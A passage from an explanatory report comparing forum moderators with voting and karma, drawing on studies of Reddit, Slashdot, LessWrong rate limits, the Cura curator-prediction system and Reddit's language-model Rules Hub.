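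The strictness also had drawbacks. After the surge, the moderators spelled out a rule against supernatural stories, which annoyed experienced writers who thought they could make a demon believable. One writer said he contributed less as a result. Another member found the comments free of trolling but not "very organic", because the rules left people so little to say.

Only one of the 12 interviewees described himself as a former member, so the people whom the surge or the rules had driven away are mostly missing. None mentioned a mass departure of authors or moderators, which is some reassurance. But Kiene and colleagues offer their three explanations as ideas for others to test. They also cite contrary research on Wikipedia, which links stronger enforcement of norms to bureaucracy and to newcomers leaving sooner. Rules that protect a community from a surge of newcomers may harm it later,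 when it needs new people and finds the rules hard to relax.

### What members think of the rules

In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) used archived web pages to collect 67,545 rules from 5,225 Reddit communities between April 2018 and December 2023. Together these communities produced about two thirds of Reddit's content. The researchers then used language models to classify the rules and to judge whether each of 3.8 million posts and comments about communities' governance was positive, neutral or negative.

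On average, 11 percent of these remarks by members were positive and 32 percent were negative. The researchers compared communities with and without a given kind of rule, weighting them so that both groups had a similar mix of sizes and topics.

Rules about who may take part, which only about a fifth of communities had, were associated with a 1.83 percentage point higher share of positive remarks, or roughly 13 percent instead of 11 in a typical community. These rules include karma requirements and prior approval by moderators, so restricting entry doesn't seem to make members resent their moderators. But the remarks come only from people who got in, since those kept out by a karma requirement can't complain about it there.

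Rules that mention karma, scores or voting were rarer, appearing in 3.6 percent of communities, and were associated with both more praise and more criticism. Communities whose rules told people what to do ("Be nice") had more favourable remarks about their governance, while those whose rules told people what not to do ("Don't be mean") had more unfavourable ones.

Leibmann and colleagues also tracked opinion after communities added a rule, using the 6,645 cases they could date precisely enough. At first, the share of positive remarks rose by 0.61 percentage points and the share of negative ones fell by 0.77. After about six months, opinion was back where it had been. The researchers suspect that a new rule works partly as a sign that moderators are responding to the community's needs, which would help explain why the effect fades. Another possibility is that moderators add rules after something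 has gone wrong, and opinion would have recovered anyway.

None of this shows that rules improve what people read, because the study measured public remarks about moderators rather than the quality of posts. It also covered only the rules that communities displayed, not how they enforced them. Communities with careful moderators may both write more rules and treat people better.

### Moderators and votes on the six standards

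The figures below come from different sites and measure different things, because no direct comparison is available. A direct comparison would require similar forums, some with strong moderators and others that rely on votes, with the results measured in each.

| Standard | Votes and karma | Moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Slashdot's metamoderators agreed with 92% of ratings, but nobody checked the scores independently | No independent check |
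| Speed | On Slashdot, a median of 148 minutes to reach +4 and 28 minutes to sink to 0 or −1 | Bluesky's own service took a median of 7.1 seconds to label pornography and 8.4 days to label rudeness |
| Resistance to manipulation | Reddit cancels nearly two million votes a day and doesn't say how many it misses | No figures on how often moderators abuse their power |
| Openness to newcomers | Random upvotes on Stack Overflow made new askers slightly more likely to return | Interviews at r/NoSleep, mostly with people who stayed |
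| Representation of minorities | In the Remesh test, the most approved comments left 18% of people with nothing they approved of | No figures |
| Effort | Half of Slashdot's voters gave seven or fewer ratings in two months | A couple of person-hours a day at LessWrong |

Moderation differs from votes and karma most clearly in the effort it takes. The LessWrong moderator who gives that estimate in *LW account restricted ok for me but not sure about LessWrong* adds that reading everything thoroughly and giving good feedback would not be sustainable, because the amount of content kept growing. At another point, the moderators were looking over about 20 posts and comments a day from newer users. If the two figures can be combined, each item took about six minutes. At that pace, the 8,000 comments a day that Slashdot received in 2003 would have kept 100 people busy full time. By then, Slashdot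 had long stopped relying on a few chosen moderators and had spread the work among its readers.

Moderators can be faster than votes when software recognises the content, but much slower when it needs judgement. Votes work less well where few people are reading. A rude reply at the bottom of an old thread may never get enough votes to hide it, but one report can bring a moderator.

Voting systems and moderators are vulnerable to different kinds of manipulation. Fifty fake accounts can outvote honest members, but they can't overrule a moderator. But someone who wants to control a forum run by five moderators has only five people to persuade, deceive or replace.

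Moderators have the most freedom in how they treat minority opinions. They can protect one that voters would bury, as r/NoSleep's moderators protect an unusual way of reading, or they can ban everyone who holds it. Voting is more predictable, because under a simple count sixty members who agree will always beat forty, whoever runs the site.

The missing evidence on accuracy would be the easiest to collect. A forum could mix random samples of posts that votes had hidden and posts that moderators had removed with some that stayed up, then ask members whether each post belongs on the site, without telling them which is which. This would show which method makes more mistakes by the members' own standards, though a forum with a standard like r/NoSleep's would have to choose judges who accept that standard.

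### Letting votes order what moderators allow

Sites that combine moderation with voting most commonly have moderators remove posts that break the rules, then use votes to rank the rest. A site that reserves places for posts favored by minorities of voters needs to remove rule-breaking posts before ranking, because otherwise people who upvote an insult could claim a place for it.

On other sites, moderators could save work by waiting for readers to vote before reviewing comments. In a thread of 500 comments, they might check only the ten about to appear at the top. Readers of the first page would be as well protected from offensive comments as before. But offensive comments would remain lower in the thread, and moderators would never find the good comments that voters had overlooked.

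Moderators also shape voting. Since 2013 Reddit has let them hide comment scores for up to a day. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (2020), Tausczik and Cupani found that 34 of 226 programming and data science communities hid scores, half of them for an hour or less. They compared these 34 with 34 similar communities that showed scores.

| Per post | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
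|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting any reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies containing links | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Blocks of program code in replies | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Poor replies | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Tausczik and Cupani think that visible scores discourage casual replies, both good and bad, but reward people for replies that take a lot of effort, such as working code. This explanation fits the figures, but the communities chose for themselves whether to show scores. Before matching, those that hid scores had about twice as many moderators. The study also counted a reply as poor if moderators had deleted it or its score was zero or less, so stricter moderation would increase the number of "poor" replies even if the comments were the same.

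### Letting votes alert the moderators

LessWrong uses karma to limit how often members can post and comment. Under its January 2025 rules, members with less than 5 karma may write up to three comments a day and two posts a week. Members with negative karma may write only one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Further limits depend on the karma from a member's last 20 posts and comments, and the stricter ones require downvotes from several people.

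A critic in *Rate limiting as a mod tool* pointed out that members could abuse karma-based rate limits by finding people whose recent comments had earned little karma and strong-downvoting them until they could hardly post. The moderators tried to prevent this by requiring several downvoters before a limit applies, but they admit that this works badly, because people who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their comments. Suppose four people have downvoted someone whose last 20 contributions still total +4. One strong downvote of 9 points lowers the total to −5, which under the listed rules limits that person to one comment a day. The moderators have since restricted the escalating limits to people whose total karma is negative.

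Rate-limited members can also game the limits. One advised others to post bland comments that nobody would vote on, so that their downvoted comments would drop out of the last 20 that the formula counts. The moderators answered that they could give anyone who tried this a harsher limit, so the formula again depends on their judgement.

In another experiment, the software only alerted the moderators. It flagged people who had received about five downvotes from members with more than 1,000 karma on comments whose scores were already negative. The moderators reviewed each case and imposed a limit in 60 percent of them. An automatic rule would also have restricted the other 40 percent, so a count of experienced members' downvotes can differ considerably from the judgement it is meant to predict. The experiment doesn't prove that the moderators were right about those people.

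### Predicting what chosen curators would approve

Cura, a system that He and colleagues built on Reddit data, tries to apply a few people's judgement to more posts than they could read. A community's administrator picks some members as curators and sets a threshold, such as 50 percent. Everyone keeps voting. For each new post, a language model uses the text, the author and how the curators and other members have voted before to estimate whether each curator would upvote it. The model updates this estimate with every new vote.

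With seven curators and a threshold of 50 percent, a post needs actual or predicted upvotes from four curators to reach the main page. For example, it qualifies if two curators have upvoted it and the model predicts that two others would. Otherwise it stays "backstage", where members can still find it and vote on it. A member's upvote counts for a lot if they usually agree with the curators and for almost nothing if their votes have no connection with the curators' votes.

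The researchers used nearly two million votes by Reddit users who had made their votes public. They trained the model on 80 percent of these votes and tested it on a selection from the rest, with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes. The model predicted 82 percent of individual votes correctly, while following the majority predicted 66 percent. This comparison puts the majority method at a disadvantage, because the data contained fewer than four votes per post on average. The model's accuracy was 62 percent for people with one vote in the training data and 73 percent for people with ten, so curators need some voting history.

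The researchers also looked at 1,500 posts from r/teenagers, a large community with many insults and slurs. Among posts selected by Reddit score, 5.6 percent broke widely shared norms. The share fell to 3.5 percent when every member with at least five upvotes there was a curator, and to 2.5 percent when the curators were members who also upvoted in a community for lesbians. The error ranges for the first two figures overlap slightly. The figures cover only the posts that Cura would have shown, not the good ones it would have held back.

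The selection therefore depends on who the curators are. When the researchers had members of different political communities curate the same 3,000 political posts, conservatives' and liberals' approval rates were negatively correlated (−0.34). Even a representative panel can still hide what a minority likes. If six curators share the tastes of the sixty members in the earlier example and four share those of the forty, a threshold of 50 percent hides everything the forty like.

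Cura is harder to manipulate than a count of upvotes, because strangers' votes carry little weight. But in one test, the researchers made the 50 users whose past votes were most similar to a given person's all vote the opposite way. The model eventually changed its prediction and was nearly always wrong. A patient attacker could use many accounts to imitate a curator's taste for months, then use them to push one post. Nobody has reported how members react to such a system, since the tests used old posts. People might vote less if they thought only the curators' opinions mattered, and the model would have less to learn from.

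### Software that applies the moderators' rules

Cura learns from examples of what curators like, whereas Reddit's Rules Hub uses rules that moderators write in ordinary language. A language model judges whether a post or comment goes against a rule's intent. AutoModerator, the older tool, mostly looks for particular words and patterns, so it misses insults that aren't listed. Moderators choose whether Rules Hub sends a suspected violation to their queue, filters it or removes it automatically (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*).

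The choice between sending flagged posts to a moderation queue and removing them automatically matters more as a community grows. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts break a rule, and a model catches 90 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of the rest. It flags 450 posts correctly and 190 by mistake. With a queue, moderators read 640 posts instead of 10,000 and can approve the 190. Automatic removal saves them that work too, but authors lose 190 posts that broke no rule. For spam, automatic removal may be worth those mistakes. For a rule against insults, where the model has to distinguish an attack from a joke between friends, the queue is safer.

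By August 2026, moderators from more than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub. Reddit had opened it to newly created communities and expected to offer it more widely later in the year, but said it wasn't ready to replace the existing tools in larger or more complicated communities. The company hasn't published error rates, but moderators can estimate them for their own rules by running a rule on old posts before switching it on and reading logs that show why the software acted. They can also find what a rule misses if they check some of the old posts it would have left alone as well as those it would have removed.
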